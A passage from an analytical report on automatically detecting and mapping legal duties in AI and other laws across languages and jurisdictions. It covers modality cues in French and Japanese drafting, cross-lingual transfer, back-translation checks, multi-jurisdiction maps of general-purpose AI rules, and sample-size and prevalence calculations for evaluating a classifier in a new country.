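French drafters, like Italian ones, often leave out "must", so "the police officer notifies the driver" can impose a duty on the officer. Sleimi and colleagues found this so often in Luxembourg's French-language traffic laws that they made "obligation" the default label for any declarative statement without another cue.

Many of the obligations they studied had no phrase expressing modality. The 200 statements included 120 obligations, 36 permissions and 15 prohibitions, but only 68 such phrases. Even if all 68 had been in obligations, at least 52 obligations would have had none. Permissions usually need a word like "may", and if each permission used one of the phrases, at least 88 obligations would have had none.

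The default works because most bare statements in those laws are duties. It would do worse on Japan's AI law, which also uses the plain present tense. Under Article 22, the head of the AI strategy headquarters "supervises" its staff, which is a duty in a loose sense. Article 19 uses the same verb form to place the headquarters in the Cabinet, but this only creates a body. The default would label both as obligations unless someone added a rule for verbs that set up institutions.

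Translators often solve this problem unintentionally by writing "the officer shall notify the driver", which supplies the cue that a classifier trained on English law relies on most. But the classifier's label then only reflects the translator's decision that the sentence imposes a duty. If the translator adds "shall" to a sentence that merely describes a procedure, the classifier cannot detect the error from the translated text.

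### Whether language or law is the bigger obstacle

Older studies show that models can learn to classify duties in several languages when they have labelled examples in each. Minkova and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2023) on German tenancy law and Chinese social-security policies, in which two kinds of model reached F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.94. Other teams they cite reached an average F1 of about 0.83 on German tenancy law and accuracies of 0.52 and 0.74 on Dutch legislation. The label sets differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the languages. High scores in German and in Chinese don't show that a model trained on one would work on the other.

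In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) tested transfer directly, though on a different task. They trained models to predict from the facts of an appeal to Switzerland's supreme court whether the court would approve it, at least in part. Only about 4,000 of the 85,000 Swiss cases were in Italian, and the rest were in German or French. They also machine-translated about 30,000 cases from India's supreme court into all three languages. The table gives macro-averaged F1 on Swiss cases for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT.

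| Training cases | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss originals | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Swiss originals and translations | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| The same, plus translated Indian cases | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| Translated Indian cases only | 49.3 | 50.5 |

Adding Indian cases raised the score by 0.7 points, a small gain compared with the variation between training runs and languages. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to having more cases, not to any similarity between Swiss and Indian law. Training on Indian cases alone failed completely. The Swiss court approves about one appeal in five, and a program that guessed "approve" at random at that rate would score about 50.

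The same study allows a rough comparison between changing the language and changing the country. Leaving one Swiss language out of training lowered the fully fine-tuned model's score from 68.9 to 58.4 on German cases and from 71.1 to 58.7 on French ones, but only from 68.9 to 68.1 on Italian ones. A new language within one legal system therefore lowered scores by up to about 12 points. Leaving out every Swiss case, while supplying Indian ones in the right languages, lowered them by about 20 points, to no better than chance.

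Poor translation probably doesn't explain the Indian failure, because the same translation software helped with the Swiss cases. A model trained only on Italian cases scored 65.9, and adding translated German and French cases raised the score to 71.9. The Indian documents differ in other ways, however, since one appeal can bundle several petitions.

Language distance can't fully explain the drops in performance that Niklaus and colleagues report. They attribute the drop on German to its distance from French and Italian, but performance on French fell further even though the training data included Italian, a close relative. There were only about 3,000 Italian training cases, so the amount of text in a related language probably matters as much as how closely the languages are related. Korean and Japanese have no close relative in European legal data, so the Italian result is a poor guide to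 them.

Detecting duties should transfer between countries more easily than these judgment-prediction scores suggest. Predicting a judgment depends on a country's law and the habits of its courts, but the wording of a sentence mostly shows whether it imposes a duty to notify. Typing and mapping duties depend more on local law, so they may transfer less well.

Evidence from newer models is thin, but it also makes the law look more important than the language. Alrajeh's 2026 test measured recall of article numbers in European and Saudi data protection law, and the choice of law mattered far more than the choice between English and Arabic. Classifying duties is a different task, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of a 2026 model on duties in Korean, Japanese or Chinese AI law. A current frontier model can almost certainly tell 努める from しなければならない when asked directly, but it's unclear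 whether it keeps them apart over hundreds of provisions when its instructions offer only the label "obligation".

### Translating first or classifying the original

If the company translates the target law first, it can keep its English classifier, and English-speaking lawyers can check the output. However, the translation may lose distinctions between stronger and weaker duties, add a subject or modal verb that the original omits, or use two names for one concept. The classifier then adds its own errors.

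Using a published translation avoids some of these mistakes but introduces a delay. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) is dated 22 August 2025, more than two months after most of the law took effect. The translation uses version 18.0 of a standard dictionary, which should help with consistency. It has no legal force, whereas the English text of an EU regulation is law, with the same force as the French or German. An English classifier can therefore be applied to the legal text of an EU regulation, but only to a translation of a Japanese statute.

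Classifying the original text avoids translation but is harder for the model. A small classifier fine-tuned on English statutes has learned cues such as "shall" that don't occur in Japanese. Multilingual models can also perform worse in a given language than models pretrained on that language alone. In the Swiss study, single-language models averaged 69.9 when fine-tuned on cases in their own language, compared with 68.0 for the multilingual XLM-R, although adding translated cases narrowed the gap to 0.6 points.

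Unlike English, Japanese and Korean put the main verb last, so the strength of a duty may appear only in the final few characters. In Article 7, a very long sentence begins with the subject and ends with しなければならない. A program that split the sentence in the middle would separate the words that mark the duty from the party it binds.

Shared vocabulary can mislead a multilingual model too. Japan's law uses 責務 ("responsibilities") in the headings of Articles 4 to 8, including the one that says citizens should take an interest in AI. The same word in Korean script, 책무, is in the heading of Article 34 of the Korean Act, which covers what businesses must do about high-impact AI. A model could easily treat the two headings as equivalent because they use what is historically the same word. In other cases, shared vocabulary helps. The Korean 기본계획 and the Japanese 基本計画 are also the same word, and both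 name a national AI plan, but they are usually translated as "master plan" and "basic plan" respectively. The two terms would therefore be easier to match in the original languages than in English.

A third option is to translate the training data instead of the target law, as the Swiss study did. A team could translate EURO-5K into Japanese, keep its labels and train a Japanese classifier. The classifier could then be applied to the original statute, but its training sentences would still be European duties. Most would probably end in しなければならない, as translations of "shall", and very few would contain 努める, so the training data would have few examples of the distinction that matters most in Japan's AI law.

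### What back-translation catches

Back-translation means translating the English version back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. It works best when a different model does the second translation without seeing the original, because the same model might repeat its own mistake or reproduce the statute from its training data. The example translations below are invented.

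| Original | English version | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 協力するよう努める (endeavour to cooperate) | "shall cooperate" | 協力しなければならない (must cooperate) | Catches a real loss |
| 講ずるものとする (is to take measures) | "shall take measures" | 講ずるものとする | Misses the loss, because both translations follow the same convention |
| *l'agent notifie* (the officer notifies) | "the officer shall notify" | *l'agent doit notifier* (the officer must notify) | Flags a difference although the English is right |
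| 应当添加 (must add) | "should add" | 应当添加 | Misses an English wording that sounds optional |

Two good translations rarely use the same words, so comparing whole sentences would produce too many differences to read. Comparing only the verb phrase that states the duty is more manageable. For Japan's law, a reader could list every provision that contains 努める and check that the English has "endeavour" or an equivalent. There are six such provisions, so the check takes a few minutes and doesn't need a second translation.

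The two misses in the table have the same cause. "Shall" is a normal translation of ものとする, and "should" is a possible one of 应当, so back-translating them produces the original words. An English reader, or a classifier trained on English law, would still give each English word a different strength than the legislature intended. Running a multilingual model on the original text as well would catch some of these cases, because its label would disagree with the label for the translation. It would not help if both models had only one label for everything from "must" to "endeavour".

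## Mapping general-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

A classifier that labels sentences one at a time can't determine whether the document they come from is a law, and in AI governance it often isn't. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules relevant to general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, and only 85 of the 382 provisions they found (22%) were in binding law. Five researchers did the work between 8 June and 30 July 2026 with the help of language models. Nobody has run a classifier on the same texts, so the map doesn't test one, but it shows what a classifier would have to find and record in many legal systems.

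The map includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The team wanted jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, so it excluded China and the United States, including California's SB 53. It looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks; evaluating models or verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

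### Which documents qualified

Every candidate document went through an eight-step scope test. A document could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI, or by addressing risks specific to general-purpose AI with a rule in one of the four areas. Rules on loss of control always counted, as did rules on AI that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Documents other than national strategies also had to direct an identified actor to do something. The team excluded court rulings, defence and national security rules, and most voluntary industry commitments. In total, 101 documents passed.

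Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their definitions and categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU's complete coverage partly reflects where the framework came from. The scope test therefore has a source jurisdiction, much as a trained classifier does. They checked one effect of their choices by repeating the main analysis without the twelve documents that qualified only because they defined generative AI by its output, and the main patterns remained.

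### What the codebook records

The codebook, which lists the fields in each record and their permitted values, went through fourteen major versions as the team found cases that earlier versions didn't settle. It separates several facts that a label such as "obligation" combines. One field records the legal status of the document: hard law, soft law, strategy, or non-binding text such as a bill. Another records how strong the provision's own wording is, such as "must" or "should". Other fields record who has the duty and, for incident reports, the recipient, trigger, deadline and consequence of failing to report.

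Researchers normally made one record per document section, so the 382 provisions aren't a count of duties. A section with five duties could be a single record, while a classifier that works sentence by sentence might identify all five.

### How the team used language models

The researchers used three versions of Claude Opus (4.6, 4.8 and 5.0) to find candidate provisions and propose a value for each field. A researcher then checked every provision against the original source and confirmed or corrected every field. The full dataset has 587 records, including 205 for rules that the team looked for and didn't find. Researchers made 116 of the 587 by hand, 373 with a model's help, and 98 with a model's help from translated text.

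Each model-assisted record carries a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate any record flagged low. No record had a low flag at publication, but the paper doesn't report how many had one earlier. If the flag reflects the model's own confidence, it could miss many errors. In Alrajeh's test of legal citations, for example, almost all of the models' wrong answers came with high stated confidence. The single-researcher check of every record is therefore probably the more important safeguard.

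That check is better at catching false alarms than misses, because a provision that the model overlooked produces nothing to review. Outside experts gave some protection against misses by giving interviews on Canada, Chile and Japan and reviewing the team's reports on the other seventeen jurisdictions. The paper gives neither the model's error rate nor a measure of agreement between researchers, so it doesn't show how well Claude would have done alone.

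Some inconsistencies remained after all these checks. The paper's summary table shows a provision on evaluation for Taiwan, but the text lists Taiwan among four jurisdictions that have none.

Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to work from the original, so the researchers used back-translation between Claude Opus and Mistral, a model from a different company, for documents in those languages. They flagged material differences for human review and consulted experts where necessary. They stored the original wording beside the English so that a Korean lawyer, for example, could check the records, which are available only on request.

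### Mandatory wording outside binding law

Schwab and colleagues sorted the 382 provisions by the force of their wording.

| Wording | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Recommendation from a body that can't enforce it | 126 |
| Requirement, such as "must" | 94 |
| Ban, such as "shall not" | 64 |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 |
| Standing mandate for a public body | 27 |
| Duty to report | 9 |
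| Permission | 7 |

A sentence classifier would probably label the 94 requirements as obligations and the 64 bans as prohibitions. Only 85 provisions in the whole map are in binding law, so at least 73 of these 158 are not binding. A tool that presented all 158 as binding duties would have a precision of at most 54%, even though its labels matched the wording of every provision.

Japan's guideline on government procurement and use of generative AI, updated in June 2026, is an example of guidance that a classifier would overcount. Its check sheets impose testing and conformity requirements, including verification before release and after a major model update. The wording is mandatory, but the guideline is soft law and binds only companies that sell to the government. A classifier that listed these requirements beside the AI Act's duties would lead a company with no government customers to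 overestimate what Japan requires of it.

Discarding everything outside binding law would also be a mistake. A Japanese expert told the team that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued AI guidance that is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it could lose its licence.

Unpassed bills cause the same kind of overcount. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria contain some of the map's most demanding duties on AI providers, but none of the four had passed by 30 July 2026.

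### Duties that come through older laws

Fifteen of the 20 binding documents in the map impose rules relevant to general-purpose AI without defining it. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategies, but the EU's term is rare there too. Of the 52 definitions the team collected, only eight define "general-purpose AI", while 27 define "generative AI". A keyword filter based on the AI Act's vocabulary would remove many relevant documents before they reached a classifier.

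Many duties come from laws on finance, elections, online safety or crime, and fall on organisations that governments already regulated. In the UK, all twelve binding provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Evaluation rules, binding or not, also apply to organisations other than developers. Across the whole map, 43 apply to deployers and 40 to providers.

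India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries require an intermediary to report material to the authorities if it involves an offence that another statute requires people to report. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its safe harbour. The duty can cover AI-generated material, but the offence triggers it whether or not AI was used, so a search for duties on AI providers would probably miss it. Even if a classifier found the sentence, it would still need the other statute to identify which offences count.

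Schwab and colleagues' scope test excludes laws that are technology-neutral throughout. A law in neutral language that didn't define general-purpose AI qualified only if it targeted a harm such as synthetic media or voice cloning and expressly extended its rules to AI-generated material. The GDPR wouldn't pass this test, even though its duty to report data breaches could apply if a company's chatbot leaked customers' personal data. The exclusion makes sense in a study of deliberate AI policy, but a company that used the map as its list of duties would miss some of the most enforceable ones.

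Reporting duties in older laws also still apply only to the events those laws were written to cover. An AI model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it is. A mapping tool might pair a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, but the two duties would overlap only when an AI failure involved a suspicious transaction.

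### Few counterparts to the EU's evaluation duty

The map contains 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but only six are in binding law, and two of those six don't require an evaluation. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

The detailed findings slightly contradict the abstract, listing two binding provisions that reach the organisation that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. Schwab and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Both statements could be true if Article 30 is only a duty to endeavour, so its wording is worth checking before anyone relies on the abstract.

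In either case, a tool that searched the other nineteen jurisdictions for their own binding counterparts to Article 55(1)(a) should return at most one. A tool that always returned the nearest match would mostly return guidance, bills and duties on other parties. Even where the topic matches, the provision may contain little detail, since most of the provisions name a kind of test without specifying what a model must do to pass.

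South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the map that use a compute threshold. South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same number as California's SB 53, but a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test to fall into the Korean class. A program that extracted only the number would treat the Korean and Californian classes as the same.

### Recording that no duty exists

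A classifier only labels the text it receives, so its output can't show that a jurisdiction imposes no duty. Schwab and colleagues found nothing within their scope in South Africa, where the only candidate was a draft national AI policy that the government withdrew in April 2026. A classifier run on South African documents might correctly return an empty list, but it would return the same list if the user had left out an important law or the model had missed every duty in the documents.

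Researchers could record a confirmed absence only after searching official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and regulatory guidance, using the same terms as for every other jurisdiction. An outside expert then reviewed the report on that jurisdiction, and the search counted as complete only if the expert identified no further document. If researchers couldn't finish the search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain". Schwab and colleagues don't claim that a confirmed absence proves there is no rule, and note that a better-resourced or native-language search might find one.

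The paper describes each of its 205 confirmed absences as a finding about a jurisdiction and an area, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations. The summary table has 25 empty cells, even with extra rows for New South Wales, Dubai and Dubai's financial centre. Most of the 205 records therefore probably mean that one document lacks a certain kind of rule, which is a much weaker finding.

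South Korea's AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree create no channel for reporting serious incidents, so a search of those two texts would correctly find none. But the financial regulator's AI guidelines ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident could grow into a systemic risk. The guidelines are voluntary, so a tracker of binding duties would be right to leave them out, though a bank's compliance team would still want to know about them.

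### Scoring documents by risk and sector

Two larger projects score whole documents by topic, using AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 documents from a snapshot of 23 March 2026, most of them from the United States. A language model scores each document on 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 economic sectors, among other things. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which uses the results, includes the rubric. A score of 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk, and 2 means that it mentions the risk briefly, with no specific measures. A score of 3 means that it explicitly describes measures and procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

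The project's researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That is too few documents to measure how well a model recognises rare topics. Hung and colleagues found risks from interactions between AI agents in only nine of 684 US federal documents. At that rate, a random sample of six would have about an 8% chance of including any such document.

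The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation study and uses spot checks in the meantime. It has already identified one serious error. A note on an older page of its map warned that the model had misapplied the category "governance failure", so the category's place among the most covered risks couldn't be trusted. The rubric that Hung and colleagues print addresses this error by counting a document that describes governance structures only if it also explains how they might fail.

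Even perfect scores would measure how much attention the documents give to risks, not how much legal protection exists. Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with ratings from 272 experts and found the largest mismatch in finance and insurance. The median expert rated that sector "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad category of risk mentioned the sector. This doesn't show that US finance is poorly regulated, because AGORA usually leaves out generally applicable laws, and finance is subject to many of them. The 684 documents also include proposed as well as enacted texts.

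The archive also includes documents that require nothing of AI companies. For example, one enacted text in the study is a flood-monitoring act's section on a research fellowship, for which AI is a possible priority.

### Scoring policies by goal

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, scored policies on how closely their text matches five goals: antitrust, civil and human rights, industrial policy, national security, and safety and security. They broke the goals down into 31 rubric items and split each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. They then used an embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between every passage and every item, and gave the policy the highest score of any passage on each item. A single passage can therefore determine a very long law's score on an item.

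The team discussed the rubrics with 24 experts and chose 91 policies, mostly American, as models of the five goals. Of these, 73 (80%) scored highest on the goal the team had filed them under. But the team had also used these policies to develop the rubrics, so the figure is closer to a training score than a test score.

A further 883 AGORA documents, all from US public bodies, provided a more independent check. The researchers spot-checked their results against the archive's own tags but report no accuracy figure. They also compared the number of documents assigned to each goal with the numbers from GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The totals were similar for three of the five goals, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because two models can assign the same number of documents to a goal without assigning the same documents.

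Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial models to apply the rubrics to individual policies, and found that the models tend to reduce a policy to its main topic. The table shows the scores of three methods for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms.

| Method | Antitrust | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model with rubrics | 50.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.5 |
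| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 0 |

Carvão and colleagues argue that the commercial models missed the law's secondary provisions, such as those on data access. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely than the others. All six models received a single prompt, written to resemble one a policy analyst might use, so a more careful prompt might have reduced the flattening of the scores.

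It's also unclear which scores in the table are better, because the paper reports no human scores. Most of the embedding model's scores fell between 40 and 65, and the researchers acknowledge that such models can compress the range. The small gaps between its scores for different goals might therefore reflect the law's real mixture of aims, or the method might not distinguish the goals well. The 20 policies chosen to exemplify safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3), partly because both rubrics include cybersecurity.

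### Who owes what

The three projects record different things, so a larger number of documents doesn't make a project more useful for tracking duties.

| | Schwab and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Carvão and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Usually a section | Whole document | Whole document |
| Size | 587 records | Over 1,000 documents | 91 model policies and 883 AGORA documents |
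| Human checks | Every record, plus expert review of each jurisdiction | Comparison on six documents, then spot checks | Expert interviews about the rubrics, plus spot checks |
| Who has each duty | Recorded | Actors recorded for the document as a whole | Not recorded |

Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure the presence of a topic "rather than legal operative force". Their method doesn't distinguish a provision that restricts something from one that promotes it or grants an exemption. A law requiring developers to test their models could therefore score similarly to one exempting them from testing.

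The MIT map has more categories, but it doesn't connect them to individual duties. A statute might require hospitals to have a person supervise AI diagnostic tools and order a federal agency to study how reliable those tools are. It could score 3 for health care, public administration and lack of robustness, and its list of actors could include both deployers and government. Those labels would be just as correct for a statute that made the hospitals carry out the study and the agency supervise the tools.

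## Testing a classifier before using it in a new jurisdiction

Without a published test of a classifier across two countries' AI laws, a company that wants to use a classifier in a new jurisdiction has to measure the error rate itself. Two lawyers could do most of the work in a few weeks by labelling a random sample of provisions from that jurisdiction. The company would then compare the output of several systems with the lawyers' labels.

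### Labelling text that the classifier rejected

If the target is South Korea, two Korean lawyers label the same provisions without seeing each other's answers or any system's output. A third settles their disagreements, but the team keeps the original labels and reports separate results for the provisions on which the first two agreed. Otherwise, a disagreement between experts can look like a model's mistake, as it did with the GDPR conditions in Dal Pont and colleagues' study.

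The sample has to come from the whole text, including annexes, definitions and provisions with no word for "must". Lawyers who read only the provisions the classifier flagged can calculate its precision but not its recall.

*ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system in daily use that extracts duties from financial rules and looks for gaps, meaning duties that a bank's internal policies don't cover. Over four months it found 1,127 gaps that analysts confirmed, and the bank's manual process caught another 47 that the system had missed, for an estimated recall of 96.0%. But that estimate counts only the misses that the manual process caught. If it caught half of the system's misses, recall was about 92%, and if it caught a quarter, about 86%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two processes may miss the same gaps.

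The problem remains even when several systems agree. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four workflows for selecting research papers all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers rechecked those 13 and found 11 clearly irrelevant, but they could not confidently exclude the other two without reading the full papers.

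For each provision, the lawyers record whether it imposes a duty and, if so, what type, with separate labels for duties to make an effort and for recommendations. For each duty, they also record the addressee, action, condition, recipient, deadline, binding force and the date from which it applies. They then name the closest EU counterpart and mark it as full or partial, or record that none exists.

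### Four systems on the same provisions

| System | What it receives | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | A list of cues that a Korean lawyer writes | How far simple wording goes |
| Source-only classifier | EU labels | Whether EU training beats the keyword list |
| The same classifier with target labels | EU labels and a few hundred Korean ones | What local labels add |
| Current large model | A prompt with definitions and a few examples | Whether the company needs to train a classifier at all |

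The Korean training labels should come from statutes outside the test, and the team should fix the prompt before anyone sees the test results. At least some of the test should come from laws passed after the large model's training ended, since the model could score higher on a famous law it has already seen. A fifth run, with a classifier trained only on the Korean labels, would take little extra work and show whether the EU data helped.

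The team scores detection by precision and recall, typing separately for each duty type, and mapping separately for each field. It also reports the share of duties with every field correct, because errors compound.

A small difference in recall between two systems may be due to chance. Suppose the sample contains 196 true duties, the large model finds 12 that the classifier misses, and the classifier finds four that the large model misses. The large model's recall is about four percentage points higher, but if the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

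### How prevalence changes precision

With recall r, false-positive rate f (the share of non-duties that the classifier wrongly flags) and prevalence p:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a classifier with recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 0.036, and apply it to 2,000 provisions.

| Prevalence | True duties | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 435 | 65 | 54 | 0.89 |
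| 10% | 200 | 174 | 26 | 65 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 100 | 87 | 13 | 68 | 0.56 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a vendor's precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence in the vendor's test set.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new jurisdiction. Moreo (2025) explains in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that this is the usual assumption under label shift. Kashif's results on HIPAA and the GDPR show that it can fail badly, so both rates have to come from the lawyers' labels.

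### How many provisions to read

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of true duties in the sample, not on the number of provisions. For a 95% confidence level and a margin of d:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

If recall is near 0.85 and the team wants to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the test set needs about 196 duties (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05²). If 10% of provisions are duties, the lawyers have to read about 1,960 provisions to find that many. At two minutes a provision, that takes each lawyer roughly 65 hours. If only 5% are duties, it would take twice as long.

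Rare types require a much larger sample. If one provision in a hundred is a prohibition, measuring recall on prohibitions just as precisely would take 19,600 provisions. It is more realistic for the lawyers to search for prohibitions deliberately and score them as a separate set. This shows whether the classifier can recognise a prohibition, though the result will be too favourable if the lawyers find mainly the obvious ones.

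Many AI laws are also too short to contain 196 duties. The lawyers can label every duty in a short law, which removes sampling error for that law but gives only weak evidence of how the classifier will perform on the next one. To reach 196, they would have to add duties from related statutes, such as those on data protection, and report the results for those statutes separately.

Sampling more heavily where the classifier is unsure can reduce the number of provisions the team has to read. Suppose the team divides 2,000 provisions into three bands by the classifier's score, and the classifier flags only those in the top band.

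| Score | Provisions | Read | Duties found | Estimated duties in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Middle | 300 | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 1,500 | 300 | 2 | 10 |

The estimated total is 190 duties, so estimated recall is 150/190, or 79%. The lawyers read 700 provisions instead of 2,000. The estimate is least reliable in the low band, where each duty they find counts as five. If they had found none there, estimated recall would have been 83%.

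*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this method doesn't need accurate confidence scores. The estimate is valid as long as the team samples randomly within each band and weights the bands by size, though poor scores make it less efficient.

Sampling by score band can greatly reduce the number of paragraphs needed when the classifier's scores are good. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares this design with simple random sampling on paragraphs about wages, which were rare in its collection. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. If those figures are standard deviations, simple random sampling would need about six times as many paragraphs to be as precise. A classifier in a foreign jurisdiction will probably separate the bands less cleanly, so the reduction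 would be smaller.

### Correcting for prevalence and resetting the threshold

If only the prevalence has changed, the team can estimate it without any new labels. The simplest method, adjusted count, corrects the share of provisions that the classifier flags:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If the classifier above flags 7.8% of a statute's provisions, the estimated prevalence of duties is (0.078 − 0.036) / (0.87 − 0.036), or 5%. But suppose unfamiliar drafting has lowered recall to 0.50 and the true prevalence is 10%. The classifier then flags 8.2% of the provisions, and the formula gives 5.6%, little more than half the true figure.

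Newer methods make the same assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better estimates than the leading alternative, but its tests used image datasets.

The team can then adjust the classifier's scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the standard correction, which multiplies a score's odds by the ratio of the prevalence odds in the new jurisdiction to those in the training data. For example, a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. If one in three training sentences is a duty and the prevalence in the new jurisdiction is 5%, the corrected odds are 1.5 × (0.05/0.95) / (0.333/0.667) = 0.16, which is a probability of about 0.14.

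Whether to flag that sentence depends on how much worse a missed duty is than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the company should flag anything with a probability above 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, so the sentence stays on the list. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on screening research papers, recommends that stakeholders set this ratio according to the consequences of missed evidence. For AI duties, those stakeholders are the company and its lawyers, not the engineer who trained the model.

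Guo and colleagues report a trade-off of this kind. Changing a threshold from 0.60 to 0.45 raised recall on complete gaps from 79.8% to 91.2% and lowered precision from 83.2% to 72.8%. The bank's analysts accepted the extra false alarms because a single missed gap damaged their trust in the system. However, the system flags a potential gap when the best-matching policy scores below the threshold, so a lower threshold should flag fewer gaps, yet recall rose. The description or the reported settings probably contain an error.

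A new threshold or prevalence doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks provisions. If a Korean duty scores below hundreds of irrelevant sentences, any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag all of them.

### How many target labels to add

Labelled examples from the target law can change which classifier ranks best, but the evidence on how many are needed is indirect. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) trained small models on increasing numbers of examples and recorded when they overtook larger prompted models. On tasks with several classes, the small models needed only 30 to 40 labels to beat a larger model prompted without examples. On yes-or-no tasks, they needed 350 labels in three cases and 4,250 in the fourth. Allowing for variation between training runs raised the 350 to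 between 500 and 900, and the 4,250 to 6,000.

Detecting a duty is a yes-or-no task, so the larger numbers are more relevant. They are consistent with the EURO-5K learning curve, which flattened at about 3,000 sentences. None of Pecher and colleagues' eight datasets contained legal text, and the models they prompted date from 2024 or earlier. A small classifier would probably need more labels to outperform a current model, and on some tasks it might never do so.

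A classifier trained on EU labels might need fewer Korean ones, but only if the EU data help. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) used 394 training pairs for HIPAA and about 362,000 for the GDPR, each matching a requirement with a text that might satisfy it. Adding all the GDPR pairs gave an F1 of 0.70 on the HIPAA test, while adding only the half that most resembled HIPAA text, by one measure, gave 0.87.

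That score comes from the best of many settings, which the team could identify only from the test scores. A team would normally choose the setting that did best on the validation data. That setting scored 0.81 on the test, still a clear improvement over using everything. It's less clear how much the GDPR data added to the HIPAA labels, because the paper is ambiguous about which data its weaker baseline, with an F1 of 0.56, was trained on.

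Ikhwantri and Marijan attribute some of the harm to boilerplate. A GDPR-related sentence about shutting down inactive sessions was a useful match for HIPAA's automatic logoff rule. Another, beginning "An Incident may include but not be limited to", matched a HIPAA-related sentence about patient information only because both used the same stock phrase. EU sentences such as "This Regulation shall enter into force" could cause similar problems, and a team could remove many of them before training.

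Guo and colleagues needed far fewer labels to adapt their system to a second bank. It scored 84.1 without adjustment and 86.3 after 50 examples. The test had only 87 cases, so the gain is tiny in absolute terms. The examples also taught the system the second bank's names and categories, not another jurisdiction's law. A few hundred Korean labels seem a sensible first batch. The team could then add 100 or so at a time until recall on a development set stops improving, and save the test set for the final evaluation.

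### Shared role types for actors

ComplianceNLP also labels actors by role. An "investment firm" becomes a regulated entity, and a "registrant", the US term for a company that files with the securities regulator, becomes a reporting entity. Supervisory authorities have their own role. A learned function matches pairs of names such as "credit institution" and "bank".

The same approach could assign the EU's "provider", California's "frontier developer" and Korea's "AI business operator" to one role. Koniaris and colleagues found that their models relied on institutional names. The approach would reduce that reliance too, since the European Commission and California's Office of Emergency Services would also share a role.

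One model with these roles classified deontic type with an F1 of 94.2 on US securities rules, 92.8 on EU financial market rules and 90.6 on the international Basel III banking standards. Experts had labelled between 2,500 and 3,200 training sentences from each, so the result shows that one set of labels can cover several bodies of rules when each has its own training data. It doesn't test whether a model trained on one body of rules works on another.

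Role types also hide legal differences. If the database stores only "regulated entity", it loses the compute thresholds that determine whether a company must report in the EU, California or both. The system needs to keep the original term and a link to its definition.

### Changes of definition

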